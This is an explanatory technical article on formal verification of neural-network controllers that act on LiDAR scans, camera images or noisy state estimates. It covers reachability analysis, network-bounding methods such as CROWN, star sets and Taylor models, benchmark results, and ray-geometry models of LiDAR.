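# Formal verification of neural-network controllers that act on LiDAR, camera and other partial observations

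## Controllers that act on measurements instead of the exact state

Formal verification of a neural-network controller tries to prove by computation that the machine it controls, such as a car, a drone or a taxiing aircraft, stays out of dangerous states from every allowed start and under every allowed condition. A proof covers every run that a mathematical model of the machine permits, whereas testing covers only a sample of possible runs. Most published proofs are about controllers that receive the machine's exact state, which is the set of numbers, such as position, heading and speed, that determine how it will move next. Real controllers usually work from laser scans, camera images or noisy estimates, so a proof about them has to include the sensor as well as the network and the machine.

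### The closed loop

Time advances in short steps, typically a tenth or a twentieth of a second. At each step the machine is in a state x and receives a command u, and a law of motion gives its next state, x′ = f(x, u). In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) set out to verify a small racing car whose state consists of four numbers, two for position and one each for speed and heading. The command is a steering angle.

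The controller has no direct access to x. It receives an observation y = h(x, ξ), where h is the observation model and ξ stands for everything besides the state that affects the reading, such as lighting, weather or sensor noise. A neural network π turns the observation into a command, u = π(y). The command moves the machine, and the new state gives rise to the next observation. One step of this closed loop is therefore

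x′ = f(x, π(h(x, ξ))).

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use a formalism of this kind in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They note that earlier work has concentrated on the special case h(x, ξ) = x, where the observation is the state itself and ξ has no effect. Control engineers call this state feedback. If the controller has only y, they call it output feedback. The output can be a part of the state or, more generally, a nonlinear function of it, as in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* by Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024).

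A LiDAR measures distance with laser beams. The racing car's unit sends out up to 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart, from 135 degrees left of the car's heading to 135 degrees right. Each ray returns the distance to the first obstacle it hits, or the maximum range if it hits nothing. Ivanov and colleagues set that range at 5 m because they found their unit unreliable beyond it. A camera produces a grid of brightness values. One benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 3,072 brightness values, although the state it shows consists of only two numbers.

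Many of the networks in this field are ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs y by fixed weights w, adds the products and a constant b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, which is the function max(0, w·y + b). As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the whole network is one linear formula plus a constant, so the function it computes is made up of flat pieces. A verifier that treats every piece separately could have to check up to 2ⁿ combinations for n units. The braking controller discussed below has 700 units in its hidden layers, not counting the network that processes the image.

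Controllers that act on measurements are either end-to-end or modular. An end-to-end controller maps the raw observation straight to a command, as the racing car's does with its LiDAR scan. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025), this design takes less engineering effort and reacts faster. A modular controller has a perception network that estimates a few physical quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle, and a control law that acts on the estimate. Both fit the formula above, since π can be the composition of the perception network and the control law. A proof about a modular controller can start from a sensing error stated in metres or degrees. An end-to-end controller produces no such intermediate estimate, so the proof has to follow the uncertainty through the raw scan or image.

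### What a safety proof has to establish

A specification usually has an avoid part and a reach part. The avoid part defines a set A of unsafe states that the machine must never enter, and the reach part defines a goal set G that it must enter at some step before a time limit T. For an emergency-braking car, A contains the states in which the distance to the obstacle is zero or less, and G contains the states in which the car has stopped. The racing car's specification has only an avoid part, which requires that the car never come within 0.3 m of a wall during a seven-second run.

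To check such a property one computes the reachable set, which holds every state the loop can be in at a given time. It starts as the set of initial states, R₀, and grows step by step:

Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, π(h(x, ξ))) : x in Rₜ, ξ in Ξ },

where Ξ is the set of conditions that the model allows. If no Rₜ touches A up to time T, the avoid property holds until T. A proof of this form has no bearing on what happens later, unless it also shows that the machine has entered an invariant set, one that the loop never leaves.

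Computing Rₜ exactly is typically intractable, as Estornell and colleagues note, so verifiers compute an overapproximation, a simpler set that contains Rₜ and may be larger. If this set does not intersect A, neither does Rₜ. The method is therefore sound, meaning it never declares a system safe when its model allows unsafe behavior. It is also incomplete, because an overapproximation that intersects A may reflect a real danger or only the imprecision of the computation. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes this as a concession to computational limits, since exact encodings exist but quickly require too much computation. In practice, a verifier divides the initial states into small boxes, or cells. It proves some cells safe, finds a concrete failing run in others, and leaves the rest unresolved.

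Simulation cannot replace formal verification, and the clearest evidence comes from a case with perfect sensing. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. An early prototype compressed its large rule table into 45 small ReLU networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) assumed that measurements are exact, the aircraft obeys every advisory instantly and the intruder flies straight. They rounded the state itself (the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds) to a grid and calculated the network inputs from the rounded values. They then worked backwards from the collision states and replayed each suspicious run on the original system, without the rounding. This usually found a collision within a minute. They also ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random simulations under the same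 assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With the vertical gap closing during the encounter, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million runs, so a single batch would most likely have contained none. In those few simulated collisions, the aircraft using ACAS Xu flew at 343 feet per second at most, while the backward search found a collision at 964.

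### Why a robust network is not yet a safe system

A large body of work verifies networks on their own, or "open-loop". A common property is robustness, which means that if the input changes by no more than a small amount ε in any pixel or ray, the output stays the same or nearly so. Such a property covers one execution of the network, but a collision results from many executions in a row, with the machine moving in between. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, but whether the turn helps depends on how the aircraft responds and on the next advisories. Bak and Tran found a run in which the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

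Robustness to small pixel changes is also a poor model of real variation. Estornell and colleagues point out that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel of an image. An ε large enough to cover such a change would allow almost any image. A network may also count as robust while giving the same wrong answer for every small change to an image.

An experiment on a physical robot gives some idea of how much the two notions can differ. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to follow a person at about one metre, using a LiDAR scan. Some networks were certified never to command forward motion when the scan showed an object within 20 cm. Networks certified for three increasingly strict versions of this property completed 5, 4 and 0 of seven test scenarios. The ordinary network completed all seven, but a manipulated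 scan could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The test was small, with seven scenarios and one robot, and a failed scenario need not mean a crash. The result mainly concerns how much task performance is lost by training for such properties. A follow-up with newer training methods and three robot tasks, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), still found that the loss in accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

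In one approach, checking the network alone is enough because the closed-loop reasoning is done beforehand. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes this approach, called VerSAILLE. It starts with a set of permitted control actions that someone has already proved safe for the moving machine. VerSAILLE uses that proof to derive a condition on the network, and every network that meets the condition inherits the safety guarantee.

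### What changes when the state is not available

Output feedback adds three difficulties to the exact-state problem: noise, hidden state and, for cameras, the lack of a formula for h.

Because of noise, the same state can produce many different observations and therefore many different commands. The reachable set must include the states that result from all of these commands at every step. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) lists sensor noise, errors in learned perception modules and outside events, such as a tunnel blocking a GPS signal, among the causes of state uncertainty. The paper also explains that sensing error cannot simply be added to standard Hamilton-Jacobi reachability as another disturbance, because the standard theory computes the best response to the worst disturbance and assumes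 that the controller knows the true state when choosing that response.

When part of the state is hidden, different states can produce the same observation. For example, a still image of a swinging two-link arm shows both joint angles but neither angular velocity, so it determines only two of the four state variables. The braking example below shows how this can cause problems.

Only cameras and similarly rich sensors lack a formula for h. For a LiDAR between straight walls, h gives each reading as the car's distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to that wall. No comparable formula exists for a camera image of a road. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a requirement on "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Those images depend on the look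 of the car, the weather and whatever else is on the road, so nobody can write the set down. Without h there is no precise statement to prove, however much computing power is available.

### A braking car that cannot see its speed

The emergency-braking benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues uses realistic constants: its car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² with the brake released and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking. The controller receives the true speed and a distance estimated from the image. Suppose instead that it receives only the image, which shows distance but not speed, and has no memory of earlier images.

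A car with speed v and constant deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Consider two cars, each 16 m from the obstacle:

| Speed | Distance needed at full braking | Distance left over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.6 m | 14.4 m |
| 15 m/s | 14.2 m | 1.8 m |

Under the same conditions ξ, both cars produce the same image, so the controller must issue the same command to both. A controller that always applies full braking satisfies the avoid property from these two starts, but it stops the slow car far too early. Much gentler braking endangers the fast car, which uses up its 1.8 m of slack in 0.12 seconds.

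If the car must also come to rest no more than 12 m from the obstacle, a controller without memory cannot succeed unless it knows the speed. A controller that knows the speed can let the slow car coast to a halt after 4.9 m, about 11 m from the obstacle, and brake the fast car fully. Without the speed, the controller must still let the slow car travel at least 4 m before it stops, and over those 4 m the car's v² can fall by at most 25, its starting value. The fast car produces the same images over the same 4 m, so it gets the same deceleration at each point. Each metre reduces v² by twice the deceleration, so the fast car's v² falls by the same amount. It is then 12 m from the obstacle with v² at 200 or more, a speed of at least 14.1 m/s, and needs at least 12.6 m to stop. (The calculation treats control as continuous.) Training cannot fix this; the network needs memory so that it can compare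 successive images.

Hidden state limits the controller more than it limits the verifier, because a proof can refer to the state x directly. Once the controller π is fixed, the loop is again a function of x and ξ alone. Lin and colleagues build their method on this observation, since the only free inputs left are disturbances and sensing errors, and the existing theory applies again.

### "For every ξ that the model allows"

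The avoid guarantee is that for every initial state and every sequence ξ₀, ξ₁, … taken from Ξ, the state never enters A up to time T. Because ξ can vary freely from step to step, the proof must also cover sequences that would not occur in practice, such as sunlight that flickers twenty times a second. This makes the proof harder, but it remains sound. The serious risk is that h or Ξ omits conditions that do occur. If Ξ contains only daytime lighting, the guarantee does not cover driving at night. The racing car's ray formula has no case for shiny surfaces, and in the real corridor a reflected ray came back as if there were no wall.

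*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) expresses the dependence as an implication: if the assumptions connecting the model to the real system are true, a property proved of the model also holds for the system. It extracts 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. Safety was the most frequent guarantee, yet only 8.5% of the labels assigned to the assumptions concerned sensing and perception. The figure is a rough indicator because some of those papers may involve no difficult sensing, but the study concludes that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it.

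Researchers have dealt with h in the following ways:

- Ivanov and colleagues compute each LiDAR reading from the geometry of the ray and the walls.
- Estornell and colleagues derive images from geometry too, by rotating and shifting the parts of a simple scene as the state changes and bounding every pixel.
- Cai and colleagues replace the camera with a perception surrogate, a trained generator that produces images from the state and from latent variables, extra inputs that stand for the surroundings.
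- Lin and colleagues drop the image and assume that the estimated state differs from the true one by a bounded error.
- *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) works backwards from the unsafe set to a description of perception that would keep the system safe, then checks by experiment how closely the real perception matches it.
- *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which turns errors on held-out data into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability.
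- *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces camera and perception network together with a table-like random component that maps true states to estimates.
- Yang and colleagues add an observer, a network that updates a running estimate of the state from each new measurement, and prove that the machine and the estimation error settle together.

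## How sets of states are propagated through sensor, network and plant

For each pass through the control loop, a verifier takes a set of states and bounds the observations they can produce, then the commands the network can give in response, and finally the next states of the plant (the machine under control). If the observation model is a formula, the verifier can treat it as an extra layer in front of the network, and treat sensing error as an extra input with a known range. The network needs the most specialised methods because each of its units can switch between two formulas.

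### Bounding a network over a box of inputs

The network y = max(0, x) − 0.5x has one ReLU unit and a term that bypasses it. It equals |x|/2, so for x between −1 and 1 its true outputs run from 0 to 0.5.

Interval arithmetic gives every quantity a lower and an upper limit and combines the limits one operation at a time. For example, if x lies in [−1, 1], then ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and −0.5x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so interval arithmetic bounds their sum by [−0.5, 1.5]. This is four times as wide as the true range, [0, 0.5], because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x. A sum of 1.5 would require x to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second. Computing the limits takes little more computation than running the network twice.

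Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding every quantity with linear functions of the input. Suppose a ReLU unit receives a value z between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the unit passes z on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero. Only an unstable unit, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. CROWN starts at the network's output and works back through the layers, replacing each unstable unit with one of these lines, until only the inputs remain. The largest and smallest values over a box then follow from the signs of the coefficients. In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5, which is exact. The lower bound is y ≥ (α − 0.5)x, whose worst value is −0.5 if α is 0 or 1, the usual fixed choices. The refinement α-CROWN adjusts α by gradient steps, and α = 0.5 gives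 the exact lower bound of zero. Every α in the range gives a valid bound, so the result is still sound if the search stops early, though it may be less precise.

Even so, the two lines allow any y from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0, where the true value is 0, and this error carries into later layers. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately. It can split the input box, or it can take one unstable unit and treat z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. Plain CROWN cannot make full use of a condition such as z ≥ 0, because it bounds each unit on its own. β-CROWN adds the condition with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Where z ≥ 0, y − βz is never larger than y, so a lower bound on y − βz is also a lower bound on y. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes this combination of bounding and splitting, run in parallel on graphics processors,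 as the basis of the best verifiers for networks in isolation. In the worst case, the number of parts still doubles with every unstable unit.

Star sets can avoid the approximation. A star is the set of all points c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ whose coefficients a satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A linear layer changes only c and the vectors v. At an unstable ReLU unit, the verifier cuts the star along z = 0 and sets the unit's output to zero where z is negative. The example yields two stars, the segment y = −x/2 for negative x and the segment y = x/2 for positive x. Inputs and outputs share the same coefficients, so the verifier keeps track of which input produces each output. Each cut increases the number of stars, and Cai and colleagues restrict the exact version to ReLU networks of moderate size. NNV, a verification tool built on stars, can also avoid the cut by overapproximating the unit's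 output.

A mixed-integer linear program states the same case distinction as constraints. For a unit with input z and output v, it adds a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ uδ, v ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces v = z, and δ = 0 forces v = 0. An optimisation solver then finds the largest and smallest output exactly, up to numerical tolerance. The program can also include the plant if piecewise linear bounds replace its curved terms. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units. The encoding handles smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), only if they are also approximated.

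A Taylor model, which suits smooth functions, is a polynomial plus an interval that is certain to contain its error. For z between −1 and 1, for example, σ(z) equals 0.5 + z/4 to within 0.019. Passing the model through another layer multiplies polynomials together. The computation grows with the degree and the number of variables, so the verifier moves the highest-degree terms into the error interval, where the lost precision accumulates. Verisig, a tool for sigmoid networks, originally used a different method. The slope of a sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so the function is the solution of a differential equation, and Verisig could analyse the network with software built for physical motion. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replaced the differential equations with Taylor models, which made the tool an order of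 magnitude faster without losing precision.

The same study found that a mixed-integer encoding matched Verisig on small networks with few inputs, but became much slower and less precise as the network, the number of inputs or their uncertainty grew. On a cruise-control problem, Verisig produced much smaller sets than NNV when both tools were tuned to similar running times. Ivanov and colleagues think this is because Verisig analyses the network and plant as one system, while NNV handles them in turn.

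### Closing the loop

A plant with one state variable shows why it matters whether a verifier tracks how the command depends on the state. Let x′ = x + 0.5u and u = −(x + e), where x + e is the measured state and e is the measurement error. The initial states fill [−1, 1]. With e = 0, the loop simplifies to x′ = 0.5x, so the true interval of states halves in width at every step. A verifier that first bounds u by [−1, 1] and then adds the intervals for x and 0.5u obtains [−1.5, 1.5], because it combines the state x = 1 with the command u = 1, which the controller issues only at x = −1. The next step enlarges the interval by half again, to [−2.25, 2.25].

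If e can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step, the true half-width r becomes 0.5r + 0.05, which shrinks towards 0.1. Treating the intervals as independent gives 1.5r + 0.05 instead. The table lists the half-width of each set.

| Step | True set, no error | Intervals, no error | True set, error up to 0.1 | Intervals, error up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
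| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.325 | 2.375 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.375 | 0.213 | 3.613 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.101 | 63.3 |

Measurement error accounts for very little of the failure. It leaves a true uncertainty of 0.1 that no verifier can remove, because the machine can be anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1]. The growth to 63 comes from the method of calculation.

Cai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of over-approximation error. One-step error arises within a single control period, mainly because the calculation loses the link between state and command. Multi-step error arises between periods, when the verifier replaces the computed set with a simpler, larger one and starts the next step from there.

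The usual remedy for one-step error is to add the plant's equation to the network as a last layer and bound the next state directly. Linear bounds on u in terms of x then preserve the dependence between them, so if the next state is x + u and u = −0.5x, the sum simplifies to 0.5x. Star sets preserve this dependence by expressing x and u with shared coefficients.

Another remedy is to divide the states into small grid cells, which keeps the overestimate from each cell small. Even if the verifier treats x and u as independent, it places the next states from a cell of width 0.1 centered at c within 0.075 of 0.5c, where the exact bound is 0.025. With 20 such cells covering [−1, 1] and no measurement error, the method gives [−0.55, 0.55] after one step instead of [−1.5, 1.5].

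However, grids add their own error over multiple steps. Before the next step, the verifier marks every cell that the new set overlaps, which rounds 0.55 up to 0.6. Further steps give 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 (not counting cells that the set merely touches). The result then stays at 0.2, although the true set keeps shrinking to zero. Even with exact bounds inside each cell, rounding alone would hold the result at 0.1. The stalled result is still useful because the cells from −0.2 to 0.2 lead only to one another. They therefore form an invariant set, and a proof that reaches them holds for all later time.

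Grid cells also suit controllers that choose from a short list of actions. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, use a network verifier to find every action the controller could choose within a cell. They assume that each of these actions is possible throughout the cell and that the machine moves to the worst cell within reach. Starting from one large cell, the method splits only cells with more than one possible action, down to a minimum size. It first runs the network at each cell's corners, because two different actions there are enough to show that the cell needs splitting. If the motion is random, the same transitions give an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, whereas an ordinary reachable set would show only that the state can be reached. Uniform grids become impractical as variables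 are added, since ten intervals per variable give 100 cells for two variables and a trillion for twelve.

Boxes also overestimate the set of states when the motion mixes variables. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box 1.41 times as wide to contain it. If the verifier draws a new box around the previous one after each of eight such turns, the last box is 16 times as wide as the original square, even though the square itself has returned to where it began. This growth is called the wrapping effect. More flexible shapes reduce it. CORA, a MATLAB reachability tool, uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets with curved boundaries described by a polynomial in a few bounded factors. POLAR carries Taylor models through both the network and the plant.

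A verifier can avoid the intermediate shapes by bounding several steps at once. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* explains that a verifier can either apply a one-step bound T times or bound a single graph that contains T copies of the loop. Akinwande and colleagues call these concrete and symbolic reachability, respectively. Concrete reachability keeps only a box after each step. Symbolic reachability expresses every later state in terms of the initial state and the disturbances, which preserves dependences across variables and time, but the graph grows with every step. Image-based loops have far larger networks, so only a few copies are feasible.

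### Working backwards from the target

Forward analysis starts from the initial states and checks where they lead. Backward analysis starts from a target and looks for the states that lead there. With disturbances or sensing error, it can look for the states that must reach the target or for those that may reach it. In the example with |e| ≤ 0.1 and the target [−0.2, 0.2], every state within 0.3 of zero must enter the target in the next step, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.2. States within 0.5 of zero may enter it, depending on the error.

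To prove an avoid property, the verifier overapproximates the "may" set, which contains the states that may reach danger. If the overapproximation contains no initial state, the loop is safe. To prove a reach property, the verifier underapproximates the "must" set, which contains the states that are certain to reach the goal, because including one state that could miss the goal would make the proof wrong.

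Running a network in reverse is hard because many inputs can produce the same output, and the predecessors, the states that lead to the target, could at first lie anywhere in the operating range. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) use mixed-integer programs to compute a box that contains the predecessors, then repeat the computation with that box as the new range. Tighter ranges allow tighter bounds on the network and the plant, and in a six-variable attitude-control problem, repeating this shrank the box's volume about 200-fold. For the "must" set, they sample points from this box, keep those whose next states all land in the target, fit a smaller box to them, and accept it only if a forward proof shows that all next states from the smaller box land in the target.

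FaBRIC analyzes most of the time horizon forward and the last few steps backward, then compares the two results where they meet. The benefit depends on the problem. Verifying a simplified car with four state variables took 1,158 to 2,928 seconds by forward analysis alone, depending on the size of the car's network, and 260 to 409 seconds per property with FaBRIC. Forward analysis covers both properties in one run, so a fair comparison adds the two FaBRIC times, giving a speed-up of 2.2 to 3.7 times. On TORA, a cart steadied by a rotating weight, forward analysis needed at most 3.3 seconds and FaBRIC only added work. For attitude control, FaBRIC was up to 1.75 times faster on the avoid property but slower on the reach property.

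### What verifiers of exact-state controllers handle now

The best common comparison of these tools is a yearly friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the 2026 results. Four tools competed on 12 benchmarks with 2 to 12 state variables. No network had more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, and every controller received its state without sensing error. Besides CORA, the tools were CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the plant, but CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN and JuliaReach bounds it with zonotopes. The remaining tool, immrax, combines CROWN with intervals or polytopes. The table shows how many seconds three of the four tools needed for a proof, with network sizes partly from Akinwande and colleagues.

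| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × units | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
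| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | no proof | no result | no proof |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The two navigation networks have the same size and task, yet CORA took 180 times as long on the one trained in the standard way as on the one trained with whole sets of uncertain states. Spacecraft docking has only four variables and simple motion, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of position, and nobody has solved it. Much of the success elsewhere depends on splitting the initial set. CROWN-Reach split it into 1,024 parts for the quadrotor and 640 for the standard navigation network. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only after shrinking each initial range a hundredfold. The tools also failed on the full initial set for balancing a pole on a cart, but CORA succeeded when every range was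 cut to 40% of its original width.

The proofs cover only 1 to 20 seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that a cruise controller has to be safe however long the trip is. Their VerSAILLE method, which checks the network against control actions already proved safe, gave guarantees without a time limit for cruise control and some aircraft encounters. The closed-loop tools in their comparison could not provide such guarantees because their approximation errors accumulated.

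Small changes to the model can reverse a verification result. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the single-pendulum property for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The same controller fails with immrax, which assumes that the network reacts continuously, and in the tests of Akinwande and colleagues, who replace the continuous motion with a simple step-by-step approximation.

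In that step-by-step setting, the new tool CLIPPER extends linear relaxation to the plant. It encloses each nonlinear term of the motion between two planes, so that CROWN-style bounds can pass through the entire loop, and it can split the states at intermediate steps as well as at the start. With the same number of splits, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the initial set alone. The properties hold in eight of the 12 problem instances, and CLIPPER proved six of these. It also computed reachable sets for the four instances whose properties fail. CORA handled eight of the 12. On the unicycle car, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, compared with 13 for CORA and 3,941 and 16,348 for two mixed-integer tools. CLIPPER was probably slower than CORA because of wrapping, since it reports boxes and the car's motion rotates them. CLIPPER could not solve the quadrotor and docking problems.

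CLIPPER can split either a unit of the network or the range of a state variable, depending on which is expected to give the larger gain. On these benchmarks it never split a unit. Only seven of the unicycle controller's 500 units were unstable in the first pass. Most of the error came from the plant's nonlinear motion, so these results are weak evidence about image-based controllers, whose networks are much larger.

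## LiDAR models built from ray geometry

A formula can compute every reading that an ideal LiDAR returns from a given position and heading, using a map of the walls. Studies from 2018 to 2021 based safety proofs for small robots on this formula. Later work has dealt mainly with readings that the formula predicts incorrectly.

### One ray and one wall

The division by a cosine comes from the right-angled triangle that the ray, the wall and the perpendicular to the wall form. If the wall is d metres away along the perpendicular and the ray leaves at an angle φ to it, the reading is

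r = d / cos φ.

The angle φ depends on the car's heading and on the fixed direction in which the ray leaves the sensor. An error in d is multiplied by 1/cos φ, which is 1 for a head-on ray and 2.9 at 70 degrees. The effect of a heading error varies much more with φ. The table shows the possible readings for a wall 1 m away and a heading known to within one degree.

| Angle φ | Shortest reading | Longest reading | Spread |
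|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (head-on) | 1.0000 m | 1.00015 m | 0.15 mm |
| 45° | 1.39 m | 1.44 m | 4.9 cm |
| 70° | 2.79 m | 3.07 m | 28 cm |
| 78° | 4.45 m | 5.24 m | 80 cm |

LiDAR rays that run almost parallel to a wall turn a small uncertainty about the car's position or heading into a large uncertainty about the scan. A car in a hallway always has some of these rays.

The pose (position and heading) also determines which wall a ray hits. For example, a car might be in the middle of a 1.5 m wide hallway, 1 m before the inner corner of a right turn. A ray aimed just short of the corner reads 1.25 m. If the car turns slightly to the left, the ray passes the corner, crosses the next hallway and reads 3.13 m. The full observation model therefore has one formula per wall and a rule that selects the formula.

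### Regions in which the scan is an affine function

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) simplified the geometry by fixing the robot's heading. The robot moves among polygonal obstacles without turning, as a quadrotor can. Each ray then meets a given wall at a constant angle, so its reading is proportional to the robot's perpendicular distance from that wall. For example, a ray 60 degrees off the perpendicular always reads twice that distance. As long as no ray moves on to another wall, the scan is an affine function of position (a linear function plus a constant).

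The method first divides the workspace into "imaging-adapted" regions, within which each ray always hits the same obstacle edge. For each obstacle corner and each laser direction, the algorithm draws a line from the corner, opposite to the laser's direction, until it meets an obstacle. When the robot crosses this line, that laser's ray starts or stops hitting the edge at that corner. These lines and the obstacle edges form the boundaries of the regions. The algorithm finds where the lines cross with a plane sweep, a standard technique from computational geometry that avoids comparing every pair. With 12 corners and 298 lasers, it produced 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. With 120 lasers it produced 23,347, so the number of regions grew roughly with the square of the number of lasers.

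The second step builds a finite abstraction, a graph whose nodes stand for sets of states. Each node combines one region with a small box of values for the other state variables, such as velocity. An edge from one node to another means that some state in the first may move into the second in one time step. The algorithm starts with every edge and deletes those it can prove impossible. To save work, it first tests edges to large groups of regions, and tests the individual regions only if it cannot rule out the group. It then marks every node that touches an obstacle, and keeps marking nodes that have an edge to a marked node until there are none left to mark. A robot that starts in an unmarked node never collides, however long it runs. Because the graph is an overapproximation, some marked nodes may be safe.

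To test an edge, the algorithm checks whether any position in the first region yields a scan, and hence a command, that moves the robot into the second. The scan and the robot's motion are both affine or linear, so the only difficulty is the ReLU network. Sun and colleagues combine two solvers to handle it. A Boolean solver picks an on-off pattern for all the units. This makes the remaining constraints linear, and a convex solver checks whether they have a common solution. If they do not, it returns a small set of constraints that contradict each other. The Boolean solver then rules out every pattern that contains the same conflict, which can eliminate a huge number at once.

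Many of these conflicts depend only on the region and the network, so the algorithm can collect them once per region before it tests any edges. In one region, only 11 of the 4.3 billion on-off patterns of a 32-unit network were possible. Collecting the conflicts took 2.4 hours for a network with 702 units in one hidden layer. Depth made this much harder, and a network with only 62 units in three layers took 3.5 hours. With the stored conflicts, the algorithm tested one edge in 194 seconds for a two-layer network with 182 units, while the same test reached a one-hour time limit without them.

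These times are for single regions and single edges, and the published experiments do not include a complete run from workspace to safe set. At the 32-unit network's 2.8 seconds per region, pre-processing all 142,487 regions would take more than four days, before any edge tests. The fast partitioning result therefore gives little idea of how long a whole proof would take. The method also assumes linear motion, apart from some nonlinear robots whose equations a change of variables can make linear. It does not model sensor noise, and Sun and colleagues left LiDAR uncertainty to future work.

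### A racing car that turns

A car changes its heading, so a model of its LiDAR has to include the cosine. In their 2019 racing-car study, Ivanov and colleagues modelled a right turn with up to four walls within reach of the LiDAR. Their model compares each ray's direction with the directions of the turn's two corners to select a wall, then divides the distance to that wall by the appropriate cosine. Because it combines continuous motion with discrete switches between formulas, the model is a hybrid system. Verisig was the only tool then available that could handle it.

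When a ray could hit different walls from different states in a reachable set, Verisig has to split the set into branches and analyze each one separately for the rest of the run. If k rays could each hit either of two walls, treating the rays as independent gives 2ᵏ combinations. But rays sweep past a corner in order, so k rays at one corner have only k + 1 possible arrangements. A verifier can use this fact only if it tracks how the rays depend on one another. Ivanov and colleagues describe complexity as growing exponentially with the number of rays.

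The car starts within a 20 cm range across the middle of the hallway. In seven seconds it accelerates to about 2.4 m/s, takes the turn and drives to roughly the middle of the next hallway. Verisig analysed narrow slices of the starting range separately to limit the approximation error. The networks came from two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. The training reward penalised large steering commands outside the turns because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

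| Rays | Hidden layers × units | Training | Controllers verified | Slice width | Average time per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 × 64 | DDPG | 2 of 3 | 2 mm | 1.1 hours |
| 21 | 2 × 128 | DDPG | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 21 | 2 × 64 | TD3 | 3 of 3 | 5 mm | 1.3 to 2.4 hours |
| 21 | 2 × 128 | TD3 | 2 of 3 | 5 mm | 1.0 to 1.7 hours |
| 41 | 2 × 64 | TD3 | 98 of 100 slices | 2 mm | 3.3 hours |
| 41 | 2 × 128 | TD3 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
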